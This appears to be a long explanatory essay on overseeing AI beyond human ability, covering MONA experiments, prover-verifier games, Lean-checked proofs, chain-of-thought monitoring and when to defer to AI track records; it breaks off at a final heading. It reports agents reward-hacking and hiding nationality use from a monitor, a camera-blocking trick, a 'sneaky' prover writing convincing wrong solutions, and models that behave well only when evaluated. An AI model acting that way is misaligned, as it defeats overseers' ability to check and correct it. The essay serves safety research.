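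Both agents could still cheat within one step by writing a program that listed the right output for each test. This sometimes happened, and the researchers penalized long programs so that the agents gained nothing by it.

In the loan environment, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalized summaries that referred to it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model relying on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

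The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The ordinary agent scored well above it, which it could do only by using nationality, yet the monitor raised almost no objections. To confirm that the ordinary agent was using nationality, the researchers changed only that detail in the applications. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

In the programming task, MONA lost nothing useful, because the extra reward it missed came from programs that didn't work. In the loan task, MONA matched fewer of the correct decisions than the ordinary agent, because the ordinary agent used information the developers had ruled out. Both tasks were designed to reward cheating, so they don't show how much useful work MONA would lose elsewhere.

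The researchers also tested an auction game in which two agents bid against each other. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding competitively. Agents trained with MONA also bid competitively, so the comparison was inconclusive.

### How far ahead should the agent look?

A third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If it blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both into the hole. If the honest solution takes 6 moves and the cheating one takes 15, the honest agent earns 0.94 and the cheating agent earns 1.85, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will cheat.

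The researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count toward the current action. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the full length of the task, is ordinary reinforcement learning. To calculate approval, they computed how a player who does the task properly would act, then how well that player would do from each position. They added random errors to these values to imitate a less reliable overseer.

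| Approval | Horizon of one step | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Pushes in one box | Pushes in one box | Cheats |
| Noisy | Often fails | Mostly pushes in one box | Cheats |
| None | Fails | Mostly pushes in one box | Cheats |

Looking further ahead made the agent more competent until it began to cheat. Noise in the approval didn't change how many steps it took for cheating to become worthwhile, but the agent had to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. This raised the shortest horizon that worked and so narrowed the safe range. Lindner recalls that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval, and says the noise did much less harm than he had expected. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided cheating better than with very noisy approval.

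The experiment is less informative about human overseers, because their errors aren't random. Lindner accepts that random noise is a mild test, since chance errors are unlikely to push an agent into a complicated trick. An overseer who consistently overrates the kind of step that prepares a trick would be more dangerous. Lindner expects such overrating to be uncommon but calls it an open question.

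A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more capable either. Lindner describes a choice between a path with rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and a path with rewards of −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead correctly takes the first path. One that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9 and takes the wrong path. One that looks three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and chooses correctly again. Because of cases like this, the researchers couldn't prove a general rule about how much safety or performance a given horizon provides.

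### Ways to construct approval

A developer who uses MONA also has to decide how the overseer arrives at his approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six possibilities, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to Arthur's knight sacrifice, they look like this:

1. *Hugh imagines finishing the game himself.* He approves of the sacrifice only if he can see how he would win after it.
2. *Hugh judges the move, assuming that Arthur will play on.* He doesn't see Arthur's later moves, but he no longer has to be able to finish the plan himself.
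3. *Hugh asks a better predictor.* This could be a team of grandmasters or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. The plan then has to make sense to them and not to Hugh, who has to trust them.
4. *Hugh plays on and sees what happens.* He rates the sacrifice by the result, either in a simulation or in the real game.
5. *Arthur plays on in a simulation.* Hugh rates the sacrifice by how that game ends.
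6. *Arthur plays on in the real game.* Hugh rates the sacrifice by the final result, with the same calculation ordinary reinforcement learning would use, and MONA offers no protection.

Farquhar and colleagues used the second approach in their main experiments and expect it to be right in many cases. The first approach is safer, but it wastes Hugh's ability to recognize good plans that he couldn't carry out.

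Basing approval more on results lets the agent learn more, because results contain information the overseer lacks. They can show that a sacrifice wins even when the overseer can't see why. But if success is measured badly, they can also make a successful deception look like a brilliant plan. Unless the overseer can tell the two apart, he can't approve the brilliant plans without also approving the deceptions.

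Suppose Arthur finds ten plans that Hugh can't understand, all with excellent measured results. Nine are as good as they look and gain Hugh 1 each. The tenth only looks good and loses him 20. If Hugh judges by results, he accepts all ten and ends up with −11. If he accepts only plans he understands, he gets 0. But if the bad plan loses him only 5, judging by results gives him 4. In chess there is no such bad plan, because winning is exactly what Hugh wants, so MONA's restriction would only lose him games.

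The researchers saw the danger in one version of the loan task, where a frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision. The agent's approval depended on how that decision turned out. The agent in training could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to influence the frozen model instead, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Filan points out that an overseer with some foresight can be worse than one with none. Hugh won't approve a step if he doesn't see how it could lead to a good result, or if he sees that it would do so through a trick. But he may approve a bad step if he correctly predicts a good result without knowing how it will come about. Filan's example is an agent that sets up another system, such as a company or a computer program, to pursue a target. Hugh approves because he likes the target, but he doesn't foresee the system's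 methods.

A prediction market could put Hugh in the same position. Traders might realize that a loan summary reveals the applicant's nationality and bet on a high score. Hugh would see the high price and approve of the summary without learning why the traders were confident. Lindner accepts this example but thinks overseers will rarely foresee the success without also seeing the problem. He has no general method for avoiding such cases.

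### Replacing the perfect overseer

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a calculation with the right way to do the task built into it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a model that had to learn what to approve. Heath first confirmed the original contrast between the ordinary and MONA agents using data that DeepMind had released, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task properly 7.7% of the time. With perfect approval, the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

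Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of play, one to predict the chance that a move belonged to proper behavior and the other the chance that it belonged to cheating, and used the difference between them as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating isn't reassuring. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. With more training, the agent might have become competent or started to cheat. The classifiers also learned from examples already labeled as cheating, which a real overseer might not have. MONA's main appeal is that Hugh doesn't need to be able to recognize the cheating.

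### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that training an agent myopically doesn't stop it from learning long manipulative plans. In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI writes a book. Hugh reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. He approves because he expects it to sell well, but either he doesn't notice that the finished book will be propaganda for AI, or the propaganda he imagines persuades him. The AI gets its reward for the paragraph immediately, so myopic training doesn't prevent this.

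Lindner agrees that the policy with the highest approval could include such a plan, but he doubts that training would find it. Training changes a model gradually, reinforcing whatever does slightly better at each step, and he thinks Ngo's argument begins with a model that already plans to deceive its overseer.

Filan replied with a story, which he admitted was unrealistic, about a model that doesn't have to plan anything. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that would leave him slightly drugged and content. He imagines himself approving of it later, so he approves of it now. The next chemical is a little stronger, and so on. Lindner had no answer to this story. For him the question is how often a step that looks good also happens to set up a trick.

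Ngo's objection is a good reason not to treat MONA as a guarantee, and Farquhar and colleagues say in their post that MONA isn't one. Each step toward a serious hack might look best to people. The model could also pursue a long plan for its own reasons, even though its training doesn't reward the plan. But the objection is weaker as an argument for ordinary reinforcement learning, which would reinforce the propaganda whenever the finished book earned a high reward, whether or not Hugh had imagined it. Under MONA, Hugh would at least have to imagine the trick before training reinforced it.

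### Superhuman play without Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can achieve superhuman performance, and they prove two results that make this plausible. In both, approval depends on how well some player would do if it took over after Arthur's action. If that player is perfect, MONA produces perfect play. So short-sighted optimization loses no performance if the approval is good enough.

The other result applies to an ordinary expert such as Hugh. If the approval Arthur receives for each move equals the average result Hugh would get by taking over after it, Arthur does at least as well as Hugh, whereas an agent that imitates Hugh perfectly only matches him. Arthur can always play Hugh's move, so it plays a different one only when that leaves Hugh better placed.

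The improvement can be large because it adds up over a game. Suppose Hugh wins 20% of his games against a certain opponent. On each of 40 moves, Arthur finds a move that would give Hugh, if he played on from there, a chance of winning one percentage point higher than his own choice would. Arthur then wins 60% of its games, although Hugh's judgment was the standard for every move.

The proof requires the approval to be exact. Hugh doesn't know precisely how often he would win from each position, so he can only estimate it or find out by playing on, which makes the approval depend on results again. The theorem also measures success by the observed reward, which may be wrong. Developers could continue past Hugh's level by repeating the process with Arthur's own results as the new standard. But this is policy iteration, a well-known form of ordinary reinforcement learning, and it would eventually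 find the same hacks.

The theorem also shows why Arthur may not play a brilliant move. Suppose the knight sacrifice wins only if the player finds three difficult moves afterward. Hugh wouldn't find them, so he would usually lose after the sacrifice, and he gives it a low rating. If he assumes Arthur will play the rest of the game, he can rate the sacrifice more highly, but only if he has some reason to believe the difficult moves exist.

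Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limit with AlphaGo's Move 37, which they write would be "difficult, if not impossible" for MONA to achieve because people didn't anticipate the foresight behind it. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks this may be too pessimistic. In the video of the match, Lee Sedol doesn't dismiss the move, and the commentators seem to understand it fairly quickly, though they aren't sure it is best. Filan thinks a strong amateur would have rated it poorly, but one of the best players of 2016 might have rated it well.

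He thinks some of the openings that Go programs discovered are better examples. People thought these openings were bad until they had followed the play for about ten moves, because each obvious reply had an answer they hadn't considered. A typical game lasts about 200 moves, so an overseer who could look ten moves ahead might recover much of what MONA loses. Lindner adds that a team of experts could debate a surprising move before rating it. Hugh could also approve of a move because he trusts the player, which would be a form of deference.

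Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgments as the approval, and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Go is a good choice because the result of a game can't be faked, so any gap between this program and an ordinarily trained one would be a real loss of skill. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to run the experiment.

He expects MONA to produce systems that are significantly better than people, but not as good as the best that outcome-based training could achieve with a well-specified reward. When he advises students, he often reads research proposals that he thinks are excellent but would never have come up with himself, so he thinks his feedback could train an agent to do better research than he does.

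The experiments offer some evidence that the MONA agent does better than its overseer would if the overseer chose the actions, at least when the two start out equally able. Replying to a comment on the post, one of the authors said that the agent's true score rose during training. But the author noted that some of the feedback came from outside the overseer, such as whether a program passed its tests or a loan decision was correct. The gain therefore isn't purely the result of approval.

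### When to accept the loss

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to train their current systems with MONA. They thought the systems were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify the lost performance. They recommended instead that developers watch for reward hacking and change the reward when they found it.

The researchers expect this advice to stop working as systems become more capable, because it relies on people noticing the problem. Training an agent against a monitor can also make matters worse, as in the loan task, where the ordinary agent kept using nationality without triggering the penalty. They compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

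They therefore make an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. A bank that must never use nationality in its lending decisions might accept MONA's lower score. Competing laboratories may be less willing to accept it for a general-purpose agent, especially since they can measure the lost performance but may not see the failures MONA prevents.

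## Can superhuman work be made easy enough to check?

MONA keeps an agent from learning plans its overseer can't evaluate. Developers can also train the agent to present its work so that the overseer can evaluate more of it. Suppose Arthur discovers that a knight sacrifice wins. If it shows Hugh all 59,049 lines of play it examined, he can't tell whether the move is sound, so he doesn't approve it. If it shows him the opponent's three sensible replies and the answer to each, he can check them at the board in ten minutes, and he approves the move. The ceiling therefore depends on the work's legibility, meaning how easily an overseer can follow and check it, as well as on who the overseer is.

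An approval-directed agent like Arthur already has some reason to write clearly if Hugh marks down whatever he can't follow. But Hugh may give high marks to a clear argument for a wrong answer. Unless training for legibility makes wrong work easier to spot, it will only make Arthur more convincing.

### A game between a writer and a checker

The OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first showed how work can become harder to check. The researchers trained a model from the GPT‑4 family on school math problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible. Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly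 optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, which are the ones Hugh would most need to check.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues adapted an earlier idea called a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

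1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that do.

The sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that fooled the previous one usually stops working and the prover has to find another.

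The game has two aims, completeness and soundness. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that solution z to problem x is correct. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and that v = 1 for all of them. Soundness means that v = 0 for every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold, though real models only approximate them.

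Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The contractors also got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they judged these as well as they had judged solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The game used no human ratings of clarity, so the solutions became clearer to people because the prover was writing for a small model.

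The game also made the sneaky prover's wrong solutions more convincing. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, which made the father 75. Contractors found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. One model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so the developers ended up with a model that could write subtly wrong solutions on request.

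The verifier's size also affected how readable the solutions were. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's initial training compute, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. If so, Arthur would learn to write more clearly by writing for a checker much weaker than itself, as long as the checker could still check the work.

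### The price of being easy to follow

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for right answers alone, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

Whether the tax is worth accepting depends on how often the solver is right. Suppose Hugh misjudges 20% of hard-to-read solutions and 10% of legible ones, with the same error rates for right and wrong solutions. Suppose also that the accuracies of 80% and 60% apply to easy problems, and that both models are right a quarter as often on hard ones, or 20% and 15% of the time.

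| How Arthur produces solutions | Easy: right before review | Easy: right among those Hugh accepts | Hard: right before review | Hard: right among those Hugh accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for right answers only | 80% | 94% | 20% | 50% |
| Trained to be legible as well | 60% | 93% | 15% | 61% |
| Right answers only, with a separate model making them legible | 80% | 97% | 20% | 69% |

On easy problems, the legible solver is no better even after Hugh's review, and he accepts fewer of its solutions. On hard problems, Hugh gains a lot from being able to check solutions, particularly if Arthur can keep submitting them until Hugh accepts one.

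The last row follows a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues, who thought they might have overstated the tax by making one model both solve the problem and explain the solution clearly. Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness, then a separate "translator" that rewrites the solver's solutions for a verifier while keeping the same final answer. They used known answers to penalize the translator for making a wrong solution very convincing.

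In Kim and Lee's tests, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%. A model trained on a version of the original game was right on only 22.3%, although they note that it couldn't reason privately before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They used much smaller models than OpenAI had and didn't test the translations on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better organized, but nobody knows yet whether such translations would halve Hugh's errors, as the table assumes.

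Both studies relied on school math problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. The method also needs work that someone can justify in words. People recognize faces easily, for example, but find it hard to explain how.

### When a computer does the checking

In mathematics, Hugh doesn't always have to follow Arthur's argument, because Arthur can write the proof in Lean and a computer can check it. Lean lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry", which a finished proof shouldn't contain. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean proofs had no such gaps. The accompanying manuscript was 249 pages long, but a mathematician who trusts Lean can know that the ten theorems are true by reading only their formal statements.

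Lean gives Hugh something close to a reliable judge of work he doesn't understand, which Christiano's critics think people usually can't have. Arthur can use any strategy, however strange, because Lean checks the proof regardless of how Arthur found it. Hugh can then approve a result that he couldn't have assessed himself, without taking Arthur's word for it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If one expert spent two working days reviewing each manuscript, the whole collection would take about six years.

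*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but that these covered only about 42% of the main results. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a mistaken plus or minus sign had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and some to correct claims or clarify assumptions.

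Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts related to his field and considered seven relevant, but only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but he told *Scientific American* that some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Hugh has to read the unverified majority himself or trust the model.

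### What the proof is a proof of

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning. Suppose Hugh asks Arthur for a sorting program and a proof that it works. Arthur proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. Lean accepts the proof, but the program always returns an empty list, which counts as being in ascending order. Hugh also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Checking the proof would not reveal the omission, because the mistake is in the theorem.

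In well-studied areas of mathematics, experts can compare a short formal statement with one they already know. The task is harder for software, where a full description of what a program should do can be long. For a 30-year energy plan, nobody knows how to write the theorem. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important.

A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the readable version is right either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong argument for a true theorem and asked it to turn the argument into Lean. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who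 saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues explain this by noting that the AI revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it, and that any valid proof of the theorem counts as success. If the written argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different one.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid motion. In one step, the paper claims a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function, while the bound in the closest Lean theorem depends on five, which is weaker. In another, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They don't claim the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does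 not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem. No program can therefore always translate faithfully, but experts can still carefully compare one statement with its formal version. If Hugh only wants to know whether the theorem is true, that comparison is enough. If he wants to use a lemma from the paper in his own work, he has to make the same comparison for the lemma.

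### Checkable, understandable and persuasive

Work is checkable if the overseer has a procedure that would expose it if it were wrong. It is understandable if he can see why it is right, and persuasive if he ends up believing it. A long Lean proof may be fully checkable even if nobody understands it. A 30-year energy plan in plain language may be easy to understand and persuasive, but the overseer has no way to check whether it would work.

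Incorrect work can also persuade experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. Researchers had sometimes asked the model to clarify its reasoning. After hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

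Hugh's ratings directly measure only whether the work persuaded him. Better checking makes his ratings depend more on whether the work is right, so Arthur's search for a high rating leads it toward correct answers. Making work easier to understand can do the same if it helps Hugh find mistakes, but it can also just make him more confident. That is why Kirchner and colleagues' game needs the sneaky prover. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no evidence that its solutions became clearer to people, although flaws in that pilot study make this a weak result.

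Many mathematicians want to understand the proofs as well as know that they are correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hugh would want to understand the proofs too, because if he can't see why a result holds, he will have trouble deciding what Arthur should work on next or noticing that he asked for the wrong theorem.

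### Reading the AI's own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps showed how the model reached its decision, Hugh could approve of the reasoning as well as the result, which is what Christiano wanted from approving an agent's internal steps. But a readable solution isn't necessarily a record of how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which is an account of how the model actually reasoned, whether well or badly. Kim and Lee's translator provides legibility without explainability, because it writes a new argument for an answer the solver already has.

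Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought itself to be legible might limit the model's performance and encourage it to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the chain of thought alone and training a second model to write a legible version for people.

It is also uncertain how long the working notes will remain informative. Gizmodo points out that in a 2025 paper, researchers including several from OpenAI called reading them a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT‑5.6 Sol's, and that auditors need methods that go beyond reading it. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about its design, which they fear other companies will extend until people can't read their models' reasoning at all.

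For a theorem with a Lean proof, Hugh can ignore the notes, since the proof is valid however Arthur came up with it. Hugh would need the notes most for the energy plan, where Arthur's actual reasons for proposing it would be some of the best evidence available.

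## Can the overseer approve of trusting judgments it cannot check?

Hugh won't be able to check some of Arthur's work, however clearly Arthur writes. He could still approve of following Arthur's judgment because it has usually turned out well. Similarly, a patient who can't tell whether an operation is the right one may trust a surgeon because most of the surgeon's patients recover. Accepting a judgment without assessing the reasons for it is deference, and it is the most direct way around the ceiling.

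In an interview about his work at OpenAI, Christiano imagined an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the design with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand the argument. If they refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

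Christiano's own proposed solution was debate between AI systems, though he admitted that societies don't have a good record of using debate to bridge very large gaps in expertise. Where debate fails, Hugh can still start with designs whose failure he can tolerate, see how they turn out, and use the results to decide how far to trust the next design.

### Is this still approval-direction?

Under Christiano's definition, the overseer, Hugh, can approve of trusting judgments he cannot check, because the definition doesn't restrict his reasons for rating an action highly. If Hugh would rate "build the accelerator Arthur recommends" above "build the one I understand", then building Arthur's accelerator is the approved choice. Hugh's judgment still limits the result, but it now does so through how well he judges advisers, and people are often much better at judging advisers than at judging their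 advice.

The case against such trust is that Arthur can no longer use Hugh's ratings to decide which accelerator to recommend. Suppose Arthur can think of 1,000 designs, and Hugh, who understands none of them, would give 0.9 to whichever one Arthur proposed. All 1,000 then have the same expected rating, so Arthur has to choose among them on some basis other than Hugh's approval. Arthur may be looking for the design that works best, or the one that uses the most magnets from a particular supplier, and Hugh's ratings favor neither. If Arthur chooses well, it is pursuing what it judges to be a good outcome, which Christiano's design was meant to avoid.

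Hugh can regain some of his influence by approving of a procedure. He might tell Arthur to simulate every design and recommend the one that reaches the highest energy within the budget. If Hugh understood the situation, he would mark down a recommendation Arthur reached any other way, so his ratings would again favor one design. But he has to be able to specify a good procedure and, in practice, to tell whether Arthur followed it.

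So Hugh only has to approve of following Arthur, who chooses the design. This lets Arthur act even where Hugh has no opinion on the merits. It also allows a kind of correction, since Hugh may believe that a design will fail but approve of building it anyway because he knows that Arthur is usually right when they disagree.

### What a track record can show

Suppose Arthur has designed n parts for accelerators, and engineers have built and tested them all without finding a failure. If each design has the same chance ε of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of ε at which that chance falls to 5%:

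$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the upper bound on the failure rate as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. After 300 clean trials it is about 1%, and a single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Hugh needs about 300,000 clean cases to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If his engineers test one part every working day, 300 tests take a little over a year and 300,000 take about 1,200 years.

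How much evidence Hugh needs depends on the stakes. Suppose he gains G if Arthur's design works, loses L if it fails, and gets nothing if he refuses. Following Arthur is better on average than refusing if the failure rate is below G/(G + L).

| Loss if Arthur is wrong, compared with the gain if it is right | Highest failure rate worth accepting | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
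| Equal | 50% | 5 |
| 10 times as large | 9% | 32 |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 100,000 times as large | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

Deference is therefore easy to justify when mistakes do little harm. Hugh can also justify it by comparing Arthur's record with his own. If 10% of Hugh's designs fail, 29 of Arthur's without a failure are enough to show that Arthur does better.

The table covers one decision at a time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which deals with when operators can stop reviewing an AI agent's actions, warns against treating a limit on the risk of each action as a limit on the total risk. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate per action will fail about five times on average over 1,000 unattended actions, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. To keep the chance of any failure over 1,000 actions to about 1%, Hugh would need a failure rate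 of 1 in 100,000 per action.

### How a clean record can mislead

These numbers depend on assumptions that the record can't confirm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the same point about statistical certificates for AI agents, which can change substantially when their untested assumptions change.

Hugh has to recognize failures when they happen. If he notices only half of them, 300 cases with no apparent failures support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, rather than 1%. If a 30-year energy plan fails, he may not find out for decades, so Arthur can hardly build a track record on such plans.

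The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 parts came in ten batches of 30, and each batch relied on one calculation that was either right or wrong, the record amounts to ten trials and the bound rises to 25.9%. Choosing the AI by its record also weakens the evidence. If developers train 100 versions of Arthur that all fail 1% of the time and test each on 300 cases, about five will finish with a clean record by luck.

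A track record supports trust only when future cases resemble past ones. Success with magnets is weak evidence about whole accelerators, where the parts can interfere with one another. The mismatch is worse for questions about the safety of AI itself. As *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains, people can't safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to measure stand-ins such as honesty instead, and the record lacks the cases that matter most.

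Review can also change how often the agent fails. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, the clean approvals bound the agent's failure rate with review, but the operator needs to know its failure rate without review. Similarly, a learner's driving record with an instructor in the car may not show how safely they would drive alone.

The most serious problem is that Arthur might behave well only while people are checking or the stakes are low. Suppose Hugh thinks there is a 10% chance that Arthur is waiting for an opportunity to betray him, and that such an Arthur would do its checked work as reliably as an honest one. After 300 checked cases without an error, or even 300,000, Hugh should still think the chance is 10%, because both kinds of Arthur were equally likely to produce that record.

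*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that this is becoming a practical difficulty. AI models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Standard tests recently failed to tell companies' ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Hugh can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of Arthur's real work after it is finished, so that Arthur can't know in advance which cases he will check. This works for accelerator parts, but it doesn't help with a single betrayal so damaging that nobody could check anything afterward.

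### How philosophers think about deferring to experts

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, connects the older philosophical debate about when to trust experts to the question of when to trust AI. On the definition he adopts, an epistemic authority is someone you correctly believe to be much better placed than you to find the truth in some field, and able and willing to help you do so. He thinks some AI systems qualify, provided that authority depends on reliability and doesn't require having beliefs.

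Philosophers disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once you have found an authority. Preemptionists such as Linda Zagzebski hold that the authority's view should replace them. Their main support is the track-record argument, based partly on Joseph Raz's work, that if the authority is more reliable than you, mixing in your own opinion makes you less accurate.

Suppose Arthur answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, Hugh does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32% of questions. If Hugh always follows Arthur, he is right 95% of the time. If he sides with himself in one out of five disagreements, he is right only 90% of the time.

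Lange thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger for AI. An expert can overlook something that a layperson knows, and people impressed by an AI's record may assume it has already taken everything into account. AI systems give fewer signs of doubt than human experts do when a question is beyond their competence. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons.

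He prefers a total evidence view, on which Hugh treats Arthur's answer as a weighty reason alongside his own. In the example, this usually leads to the same choice as preemptionism. When Hugh and Arthur disagree, Arthur is right 89% of the time, so Hugh should still follow it. But suppose Hugh knows that the proposed site for the accelerator floods, which Arthur's data doesn't include, and that he is right 99% of the time on questions like this one. If Arthur's accuracy is still 95%, it is right in only 16% of their disagreements about such questions, and Hugh should trust his own judgment.

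Lange's rule is to defer by default to an AI with an established advantage, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

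These conditions require Hugh to keep reviewing his trust in Arthur. Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily meet the standard, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

The rule is sensible, but it depends on Hugh noticing that one of the conditions holds. As Mitchell and colleagues argue, people get worse at noticing such things the longer they rely on automation. A second AI may also fail to disagree because it makes the same mistakes as the first. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that people can reasonably trust a calculator because they understand well enough what it does and what it can't do. But they know much less about where Arthur's abilities end.

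### Handing decisions to AI systems

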